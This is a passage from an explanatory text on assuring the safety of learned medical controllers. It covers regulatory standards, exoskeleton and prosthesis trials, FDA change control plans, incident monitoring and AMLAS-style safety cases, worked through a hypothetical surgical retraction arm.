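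IEC 60601-1-10 deals more directly with the controller's behaviour, although it is meant for physiological variables. It requires developers to describe how a controller responds to a new target or a disturbance, including how far it overshoots and how long it takes to settle. If the retraction arm aims for a pull of 1.5 newtons and peaks at 1.8, its overshoot is 20% and the pull stays below the limit of 2 newtons. In stiffer tissue the overshoot might rise to 40%, and the pull would then peak at 2.1 newtons, above the limit. The developer can measure overshoot without understanding the network, but the result applies only to the kinds of tissue tested.

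### Proofs and failure rates

Medical standards set precise limits for hazards that engineers know how to measure. For example, IEC 60601-1 normally allows at most 10 microamperes of leakage current through a patient from a part suitable for direct contact with the heart. It sets no comparable limit on how often software may command a dangerous movement.

Other industries go further. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four levels of integrity. For a safety function that works continuously, the third level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The retraction arm works for five minutes per procedure, so the limit would be fewer than one failure in 120 million procedures. The standard also recommends formal methods for software at its higher levels, most strongly at the highest. US and EU medical device laws don't require manufacturers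 to follow IEC 61508.

Adopting such a number for learned surgical controllers would achieve little at present. No one could run 120 million procedures to check it. The standard also applies its calculated rates mainly to random hardware failures and relies on careful development methods for software. A much looser limit, such as one serious injury in 1,000 procedures, would be testable, but it would be arbitrary unless regulators varied it by operation, because the benefits and existing complication rates differ so much between operations.

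None of these laws sets an amount of testing that a manufacturer can skip because it has verified its network. A reviewer can still give weight to a proof that addresses a specific requirement. Suppose the manufacturer proves that the final layer of the software never outputs a speed above 20 mm per second. If the proof covers the exact file on the robot, the reviewer needs few further tests of that output and can concentrate on whether the motor moves at the commanded speed. A proof that the policy never moves towards the *estimated* position of the vessel would replace much less testing, because the reviewer would still need evidence about the real vessel and the tissue around it.

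## Controllers that change after approval

A regulator approves a learned controller based on evidence from one version of the software on one kind of robot, tested on certain patients. Over the following years, instrument cables stretch, surgeons take on harder cases, and the manufacturer releases new versions. Some controllers also keep learning while a patient uses them. How much of the original evidence still applies depends on what changed.

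| Evidence | Same controller, new conditions | Manufacturer retrains the policy | Policy learns on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network's output | Valid for inputs in the proved range | Repeat on the new file | Lapses at the first update |
| Force limit in the hardware | Valid unless parts wear | Valid | Valid |
| Theorem about an action filter | Check the filter's model again | Valid if the model's error limits still hold | Valid if the model's error limits still hold |
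| Failure rate from trials | Repeat, or correct for the new mix of patients | Repeat | No fixed policy to test |

A safety filter's theorem usually covers any policy, including a retrained one, but the developer may have measured the model's errors only on movements that the old policy made. If the new policy moves differently, for example by pulling a tissue flap sideways, the errors may be larger, and the developer has to measure them again.

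### A frozen exoskeleton controller

Prostheses and exoskeletons are the best examples of such changes, because people have worn them. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a hip exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps to swing the legs. They trained it entirely in simulation, on a virtual wearer with 208 muscles, and rewarded it for reducing muscle effort. They then copied the trained controller to the real device without tuning it on anyone.

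Eight people tested the exoskeleton in each of three activities. Compared with wearing no exoskeleton, they used on average 24.3% less energy for walking, 13.1% less for running and 15.4% less for climbing stairs. The motors could produce at most 18 newton-metres of torque. If the wearer's range of hip movement differed from that of the reference gait by more than 50%, the controller set its assistance to zero. The paper's main text does not mention falls or other adverse events.

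The cut-off detects only large changes. Suppose the hip moves through 40 degrees in the reference gait. A wearer who develops a limp and whose hip moves through only 25 degrees stays within the limit, so the exoskeleton keeps giving help designed for a healthy gait. Luo and colleagues say the controller cannot be directly applied to people with impaired gait. The results for healthy wearers would therefore not cover this person, even though the software had not changed.

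Switching off is a plausible fallback for an exoskeleton because the wearer can usually keep walking. However, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* that their exoskeleton, which weighs almost 6 kg, increased the energy needed for walking by 13.1% when its motors gave no help.

The wearer also adapts to the device. Yuan and colleagues point out that wearers recruit muscles and coordinate their legs differently once an exoskeleton applies torque, so even a frozen controller can change its own operating conditions. Their participants practised for only ten minutes with each active controller, so the results don't show how people would walk with the device after a month.

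### Similar averages, different people

Yuan and colleagues also illustrate what a software update can do. They tested their policy and an earlier one, from *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026), on the same device with the same eight healthy adults in the same session. Both policies were trained in simulation, and neither changed during the tests. The table shows how much energy walking took with each policy, compared with wearing no exoskeleton.

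| | Energy saved, earlier policy | Energy saved, later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight people | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Participant 1 | 9.0% | 20.1% |
| Participant 5 | 4.4% | −4.9% |
| Participant 6 | 14.5% | 6.9% |

The averages are close, but Participant 5 saved energy with the earlier policy and used more with the later one. Some of these differences may be noise, because each person walked with each policy only once, for about six minutes. The later policy's average energy saving compared with wearing no exoskeleton was also not statistically significant. Still, a manufacturer who compared only the averages could release an update that made some users worse off.

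The trials had a software torque limit, an emergency stop and an operator who supervised throughout. The earlier policy never commands more than about 80% of the permitted torque, so the team set its limit at 15 newton-metres and the later policy's at 12. Both policies then produced a peak torque of about 12 newton-metres. If a manufacturer had installed the later policy and left the limit at 15, the peak could have risen by a quarter. The guarantee of "never more than 15" would still have held, but wearers could have felt torques that the earlier policy never produced in testing.

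### Learning on the wearer

In *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wen and colleagues (2020) had an algorithm learn to adjust 12 settings of a powered knee while people wore it, such as its stiffness in each phase of a step. One able-bodied person and one person with an amputation walked on a treadmill at a fixed speed. The knee reached its target movement after an average of about 300 gait cycles, or ten minutes of walking.

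The same research group then introduced a faster algorithm, called policy iteration with constraint embedded, in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2020). The constraint applies to the algorithm's internal numbers and ensures that its calculation has a best answer, but it does not limit the risk of a fall. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), the group replaced the fixed target with the movement of the wearer's other knee and tested this on two able-bodied people.

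In *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) extended this work to a commercial product, using the faster algorithm on Össur's Power Knee. Three people without amputations wore the knee on an adapter and walked back and forth along a 5-metre walkway. The algorithm could change only four settings, which prosthetists already use to fit the knee, and the manufacturer's controller still ran the motor.

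Several limits protected the participants:

- Each setting had to stay within its permitted range.
- One adjustment could move a setting by at most 15% of that range.
- The software made an adjustment only every six gait cycles.
- The target angles lay within ranges that the researchers considered safe for walking.
- Participants wore an overhead safety harness.

All four trials reached the target after 8 to 18 adjustments, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. One of the three participants did two trials, with different targets, and stumbled in both. Nobody fell and the harness never had to catch anyone, but with only three people, that result is consistent with a fall risk of up to 63% per person, at 95% confidence.

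The algorithm did very little learning on these three people. It began with a policy learned from 150 adjustments on a fourth person and was due to update it after every 12 adjustments, but only one trial reached 12. In the others, a fixed policy adjusted the settings, so a developer could have tested that policy in advance.

### Four settings or ten thousand weights

A developer can assure the safety of a tuner with four bounded settings much more easily than that of a policy that keeps relearning. Testing the tuner at the lowest, middle and highest value of each setting takes 81 combinations. Yuan and colleagues' exoskeleton network is small, but its layer sizes imply about 10,800 adjustable parameters, and nobody could test every network that retraining might produce.

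Suppose tests show that for every permitted combination of settings, and every permitted change between them, the chance of a fall before the next adjustment is at most one in 10,000. The chance of a fall during 18 adjustments is then at most 18 in 10,000, or 0.18%. This limit holds whatever the algorithm has learned, so the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the learning itself.

The limit has to hold for each combination, not just on average, because a learning algorithm could settle on the one dangerous combination if that combination gives the best knee angles. The developer also has to assume that settings between the tested values are not much worse than the nearest tested ones. Both stumbles that Liu and colleagues report happened within the permitted ranges, so bounds alone don't make every setting safe.

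*Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for stroke patients that freezes most of the network and retrains only the final part on a small amount of data from the clinic. Retraining that part can still change every output, so freezing the rest is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The method also restricts the exoskeleton's actions to a "safe corridor", and a developer could base a safety claim on this restriction without relying on the retrained part.

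For the retraction arm, the developer could freeze the policy and let the software adjust only the target pull, between 0.5 and 1.5 newtons. Letting the whole policy learn during surgery would mean trying untested actions next to an artery, which can't be protected the way a harness protects a person from a fall.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA authorises planned changes as part of the first application, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

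The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It covers 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval applications, and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan contains the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

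A short plan for the retraction arm might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part of the plan | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the policy on new recordings of gallbladder operations so that it keeps the target in view more often. Make at most ten updates in five years. Keep the same sensors, grip, action filter and limits on distance, force and speed. |
| Modification protocol | Freeze the new policy and repeat every proof on the exact file. Test it on 528 fresh tissue specimens and reject it if it breaks any limit. Replay the conditions of all earlier failures. Release it to a tenth of hospitals first. |
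| Impact assessment | Benefit: a clearer view. Risks: harder pulls on stiff tissue, and movements that surgeons don't expect. Controls: the unchanged filter and slipping grip, and advance notice to surgeons. |

When a controller is updated repeatedly, each update needs to be tested on more specimens to keep the overall chance of passing an unsafe policy low. With 299 specimens, a policy that breaks a limit in 1% of procedures would pass 5% of the time. If ten updates were all that bad, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. With 528 specimens per update, each would pass only 0.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten passed would stay below 5%. Testing all ten would take 5,280 specimens. Even then, a 1% violation rate is high for a robotic arm operating beside a blood vessel.

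Several changes would fall outside this plan:

- **A new operation.** The gallbladder tests would not represent bowel surgery.
- **A new grip or looser limits.** The plan relies on both staying the same to control the risks of a new policy.
- **Less supervision.** The original application assumed that a surgeon was watching.
- **Learning during surgery.** The protocol tests a frozen policy, and there would be none to test.
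- **A repair that nobody foresaw.** If the arm turned out to tear a certain kind of scar, the manufacturer might need a new sensor to detect it, which the plan doesn't mention.

The last exclusion matters most for safety because a plan speeds up improvements the manufacturer can predict, while the most urgent change may be a response to something the manufacturer did not expect.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as substantial.

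### Drift and rare failures

*Drift* is a gradual change in the conditions a controller operates under or in how well it performs. Software can detect some drift by comparing recent sensor readings with those from the approval tests. If tissue in the original trials had an average stiffness of 0.3 newtons per millimetre and this month's patients average 0.4, the manufacturer should investigate, even if nobody has been hurt. This comparison can't detect changes in things the robot doesn't measure, such as the share of patients with a vessel under fat.

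Injury counts measure harm directly, but injuries accumulate slowly. Suppose an update doubles the arm's injury rate from one in 1,000 procedures to one in 500, and hospitals together perform 20 procedures a day. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the manufacturer needs data from about 9,100 procedures, which takes 15 months. By then the update would have injured about nine more patients than the old version. Damage that surgeons discover only days or weeks later adds to the delay.

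Near misses are more common, so they can give an earlier warning. If the tip comes within 3 mm of the vessel in 5% of procedures and the update doubles this to 10%, about 170 procedures are enough to detect the change with the same error rates. At 20 a day, that takes less than nine days. It also helps to track how often the filter blocks the policy and how often the surgeon takes over.

The number of near misses is only a proxy for the number of injuries, and one can fall while the other rises. If the camera fails to detect a vessel, close approaches to it also go unrecorded, so the manufacturer still needs independent records, such as surgeons' reports and later scans.

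A log should link each procedure to the exact software version, sensor readings, proposed actions, filter interventions and the patient's later outcome. Without the version number, an investigator can't tell whether an injury came before or after an update. Storing fifty four-byte readings at each of 6,000 decisions takes only about 1.2 megabytes.

*Rollback* means going back to the previous version. The evidence from that version's tests still applies only if the robot and patients are like those in the tests. If hospitals have fitted new cameras since then, the old version may perform worse than it used to. A prosthesis wearer who has adapted to the new version may also stumble after a rollback.

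Releasing an update to a tenth of hospitals first limits the number of patients at risk, but it also slows detection. With two procedures a day instead of 20, the 170 procedures take 85 days.

### What incident reports show

No reinforcement-learning surgical robot is in use, so the nearest evidence comes from other devices with artificial intelligence. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, covers several such devices. One is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, while the surgeons move the instruments themselves.

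TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients have sued, alleging that the artificial intelligence contributed to their strokes. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its artificial intelligence caused any injury, and Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

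The rise from eight reports to at least 100, or from under three a year to about 25, is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the new software caused harm. Reuters gives no figures for how often surgeons used the system. In a hypothetical case where they used it five times as often and became twice as likely to report problems, reports would have risen about tenfold with no change in safety. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, can't establish blame on their own, and sometimes describe the same incident more than once. Hospitals may also fail to report injuries, so the true number could be higher.

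An investigator would need to know how many operations used each software version, whether the new feature was on, and how similar patients fared without it. Even a single report can be hard to interpret. Medtronic itself reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that the device had missed only one, but it did not fully explain what had gone wrong in each case.

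Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's list of devices that use artificial intelligence. At least 115 of the reports, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern broken parts or user errors, or may not name a cause.

Recalls are a better-documented signal, because a manufacturer has acknowledged a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which Reuters cites, matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. None of the devices is known to be a reinforcement-learning robot.

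About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This percentage measures how early recalls happen, so it doesn't mean that manufacturers recall these devices twice as often. Many of the devices were also new, so there had not yet been time for late recalls.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance date and medical specialty. A causal link is plausible, since validation should catch some errors before sale. But companies that skip it may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they build their products.

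Lee, Kramer and colleagues did not count software updates unless the manufacturer labelled them as recalls. A manufacturer that corrects a learned controller every few months could therefore have a clean record in such a study even if early versions of the controller had injured patients.

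## Assembling the safety argument

By the end of development, the maker of the retraction arm might have limits on distance, force and speed; a training log; an action filter with a theorem; a proof about the network; several thousand trials; and a plan for monitoring. Each supports a different claim, and none of those claims is that the risk to patients is acceptable. A *safety argument*, also called a safety case, is a written explanation of how they support that conclusion, so that someone who doubts it can look for the weakest step.

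### What an argument contains

A developer might claim that the arm injures fewer than one patient in 1,000. The *evidence* might be records of 2,995 injury-free trials on fresh tissue specimens. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the records to the claim, including why results on specimens should apply to patients. An *assumption* is a statement that the reasoning relies on but doesn't support, such as that the examiners would have noticed any injury. *Counter-evidence* counts against the claim or weakens the reasoning. If all the specimens came from healthy young pigs, the argument should include that fact and the developer's response to it.

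*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires a safety argument to name the application and operating environment it covers. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that many industries use to present arguments, with lines from each claim down to its supporting claims and evidence.

### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

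AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety argument of a machine-learning component while the component is being developed. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Both versions have six stages, each ending with a written piece of the argument.

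| Stage | What AMLAS-RL must produce | Example for the retraction arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | The policy's share of the distance limit, given the filter and the grip |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in terms engineers can test | Contact with the vessel in fewer than one procedure in 1,000 |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, and plans for training, internal tests and verification | Some simulated vessels must lie under fat |
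| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The frozen policy and every reward function the team tried |
| 5. Verification | Results from a separate team, and a log of its methods | Trials that start close to the vessel |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | What the arm does when the camera fails |

The third stage changes the most. AMLAS requires three sets of data, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL requires three plans instead. The quality requirements for data then apply to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions, supply inputs like those of the real sensors, and let the policy revisit important situations often enough.

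Requirements also have to cover whole runs. A single pull on the flap can be harmless or harmful depending on the pulls that follow, so engineers can't label each action as right or wrong in advance. For the same reason, the log of erroneous behaviour has to record sequences of states.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. If those requirements set a 2-newton limit that is too high for a patient's tissue, a team could complete all six stages without finding out. The method also covers only the learned component, so the team needs a separate argument for the arm's grip, the filter and the surgeon. The York programme has published companion guidance, called SACE, for whole autonomous systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes it as the first detailed process of its kind.

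### A vehicle that passed its general tests

Imrie and colleagues applied AMLAS-RL to a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The developers trained it with a model-free algorithm and tested it themselves. A verification team then ran tests from a plan that the developers had not seen. The team also used 5,000 more trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, and checked whether that model met the requirements.

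| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements until the verification team started it 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle, where it failed two. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to the third stage and revise its plans.

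An outside reader could also challenge the passing results. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 58%, at 95% confidence. The limit of 20 time steps applies to each mission, but the reported test result is an average, which can be below 20 even if many missions exceed the limit. The published formulas for the simplified model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the software used the right codes, but a developer who made this mistake in a real proof could prove the wrong property.

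### A medical example

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to AI Clinician, a non-robotic medical system that uses model-free reinforcement learning. The system recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail.

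The researchers defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure. They then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each one, a value they found by trial and error. The table compares the policies with what clinicians did at 984,269 recorded decision points.

| Who or what decides | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
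|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians. The original policy had already achieved more than half of that improvement, and retraining removed only about 6% of the hazardous choices that remained. No patient received the recommended doses, so the counts can't show whether anyone would have been better off.

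The hazard definitions are also open to challenge. In patients with low blood pressure, 53.7% of the clinicians' decisions counted as hazardous. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the penalty also discouraged some reasonable care. The researchers call their approach "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right.

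### The argument for the retraction arm

The top claim for the retraction arm might read as follows, with invented numbers:

*In planned gallbladder removals on adults with no earlier surgery in the upper abdomen, with a surgeon at the table and software version 1.0, the arm injures fewer than one patient in 1,000.*

The claim excludes patients with scarring because the trials included no scarred tissue. The claim has seven pieces of support, each of which depends on an assumption. The developer should know what would show each assumption to be false.

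| Support | Assumption that could bring it down | Observation that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Safety properties: keeping the distance, force and speed limits prevents most injuries | Tissue survives any pull below 2 newtons | An injury after a run that broke no limit |
| Training record: the policy met its cost limit in simulation | The simulator includes every relevant hazard | A patient whose anatomy appeared in no training episode |
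| Action filter: it blocks actions that could lead out of the safe set | The estimated vessel position is never wrong by more than 3 mm | An ultrasound measurement that differs from the camera's by more than 3 mm |
| Network proof: the policy never moves the tip towards the estimated vessel position from less than 5 mm away | The robot runs the exact file that the team verified | A mismatch between the two files' digital fingerprints |
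| Trials: 2,995 specimens and no injuries | The specimens respond like patients' tissue | Forces in patients outside the range measured on specimens |
| Supervision: the surgeon can take over | The surgeon notices a fault and reacts within one second | Slower reactions in drills with simulated faults |
| Monitoring: near misses give early warning | Near misses become more common when injuries do | Injuries in hospital records with no near miss in the arm's log |

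A developer can find out how much each part of the argument matters by removing it. Removing the training record would weaken the argument only a little, because the trials test the finished policy however it learned. The trials matter more because they are the only support for the figure of one in 1,000. They are also the easiest part to challenge, because specimens on a bench don't breathe or bleed. Applying the figure to people would also require animal tests and a first study in patients.

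The assumption about supervision is harder to meet for a learned policy than for a programmed one. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study of AI advice on treating sepsis, points out that a system trained by reinforcement learning is meant to improve on current practice, so some of its good recommendations will surprise clinicians. Clinicians have to tell these apart from harmful ones, possibly without any explanation. A surgeon who sees the robot's arm pull in an unusual direction has to make the same kind of judgment in about a second.

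Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor key assumptions during use and to plan a response in case one fails. The observations in the last column therefore need sensors, alarms and people responsible for them. If the ultrasound and the camera disagree by more than 3 mm, for example, the arm should start its fallback action and alert the surgeon.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the policy proposes a harmful action in one procedure in 100, and the filter misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two failures are independent, the injury rate is

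1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

However, the policy and the filter both get the vessel's position from one camera. Suppose the camera misplaces the vessel in one procedure in 2,000, and half of those procedures end in injury. This cause alone gives an injury rate of

1/2,000 × 1/2 = 1/4,000

The true rate is therefore at least one in 4,000, 25 times the figure for independent failures. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

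Ordinary tests can easily miss a camera error that affects both the policy and the filter. If engineers send harmful commands to the filter together with the correct vessel position, they will measure a miss rate of one in 1,000. In use, the filter would miss about one harmful action in 40, because the same camera error misleads both the policy and the filter. Even a test of 1,000 complete procedures could miss the problem, since there is a 61% chance that none of them would include a wrong vessel position.

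The two causes together produce about 26 injuries per 100,000 procedures. Making the filter ten times better would reduce this only to about 25. Instead adding an ultrasound probe that caught nine out of ten misplaced vessels would reduce it to 3.5. A second camera would help much less if the error usually comes from a layer of fat, which would hide the vessel from both cameras.

Safeguards can also fail together for reasons outside the hardware. The simulator and the filter may both use stiffness limits from the same few specimens. The surgeon and the policy may both rely on the same misleading camera image. The developer can find these shared dependencies by listing the sensors, data, software and people that each safeguard depends on and looking for items that appear on more than one list.

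### Rewriting overstated claims

A claim that promises too much often leaves out the conditions, the number of trials or what was measured. Adding these details usually makes the claim supportable. The results in the right-hand column are invented.

| Overstated | Supportable |
|---|---|
| The policy is provably safe. | Whenever the estimated vessel distance is below 5 mm, the policy in version 1.0 never commands a move towards the estimated position. |
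| No injuries occurred, so the robot is safe. | Examiners found no injury in 100 independent trials on fresh specimens. At 95% confidence, the rate of detectable injury on such specimens is below 3%. |
| The filter guarantees that the arm never touches the vessel. | The filter keeps the tip at least 2 mm away if the run starts in the safe set, the position error stays below 3 mm and the vessel moves no faster than 5 mm/s. |
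| A surgeon can always step in. | In drills with simulated faults, 28 of 30 surgeons took over within one second. |

The supportable versions are also easier to disprove. One logged command towards the vessel from an estimated 4 mm away would refute the first, but it is unclear what would refute "provably safe".

Published claims can also need narrowing to fit their evidence. *SSP* concludes that its method "can strictly enforce safety". Its evidence supports the claim that, in ten trials on a real robot, the filtered reinforcement-learning policy stayed out of a fixed zone whose position the researchers had supplied.

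### Criticisms of safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, his report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident because they had created a "culture of paper safety". Haddon-Cave also wrote that safety cases should be about managing risk, not assuming safety.

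The Nimrod case illustrates *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer and prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage this bias because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. He also notes that certification of medical devices increasingly requires safety cases.

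Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety researchers at York, accept confirmation bias as a credible objection to safety cases. They reject some other objections because they rest on false premises, such as that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Starting early helps only if someone is also trying to prove the developer wrong. The vehicle example is mildly encouraging because its weakness was found in tests that the developers had neither designed nor seen. For the retraction arm, the developer could pay a separate team to write the best possible argument that the arm is dangerous, and publish it with the safety case.

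Safety cases can also give a false impression of precision. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the seven supports for the arm's safety case. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven hold is about 70%. If the doubts are related in an unknown way, the chance could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. The 95% figures are also mostly judgements. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. A developer can still give numbers for what the trials measured, but should describe the remaining doubts in words.

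Another criticism is that the people who judge the argument may not be independent of the developer. The developer chooses the tests, holds the data and writes the case, and in the EU also chooses and pays the notified body that assesses the device. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the culture of regulation among the main criticisms of such cases, along with a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument. AMLAS addresses the lack of guidance better than the dependence on regulatory culture. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent for more critical components, with separate data, teams or even organisations, but an independent test team can still work for the same client. An assessor of the retraction arm could check the developer's claims better with the raw logs and the right to run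 trials on the frozen controller.

The work of documentation is a further concern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's pedestrian-braking system, reports that AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence for one component. A small company could spend much of its effort on documents and have less left for trials.

There is little good evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson has written that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison proves little on its own, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case, and comparing industries can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of the underlying danger. Habli and colleagues reply that nobody has established the effectiveness or value for money of most other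 safety activities either, which is a fair point about the alternatives but not evidence that safety cases work.

The evidence on AMLAS mostly concerns its adoption. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, list its uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and its influence on defence guidance. None of this shows that AMLAS reduces injuries, and finding out would take many years of accident data. Researchers could get an earlier answer by planting known faults in a controller and comparing how many faults two groups of reviewers find. One group would have a safety argument, and the other would have only the test reports.
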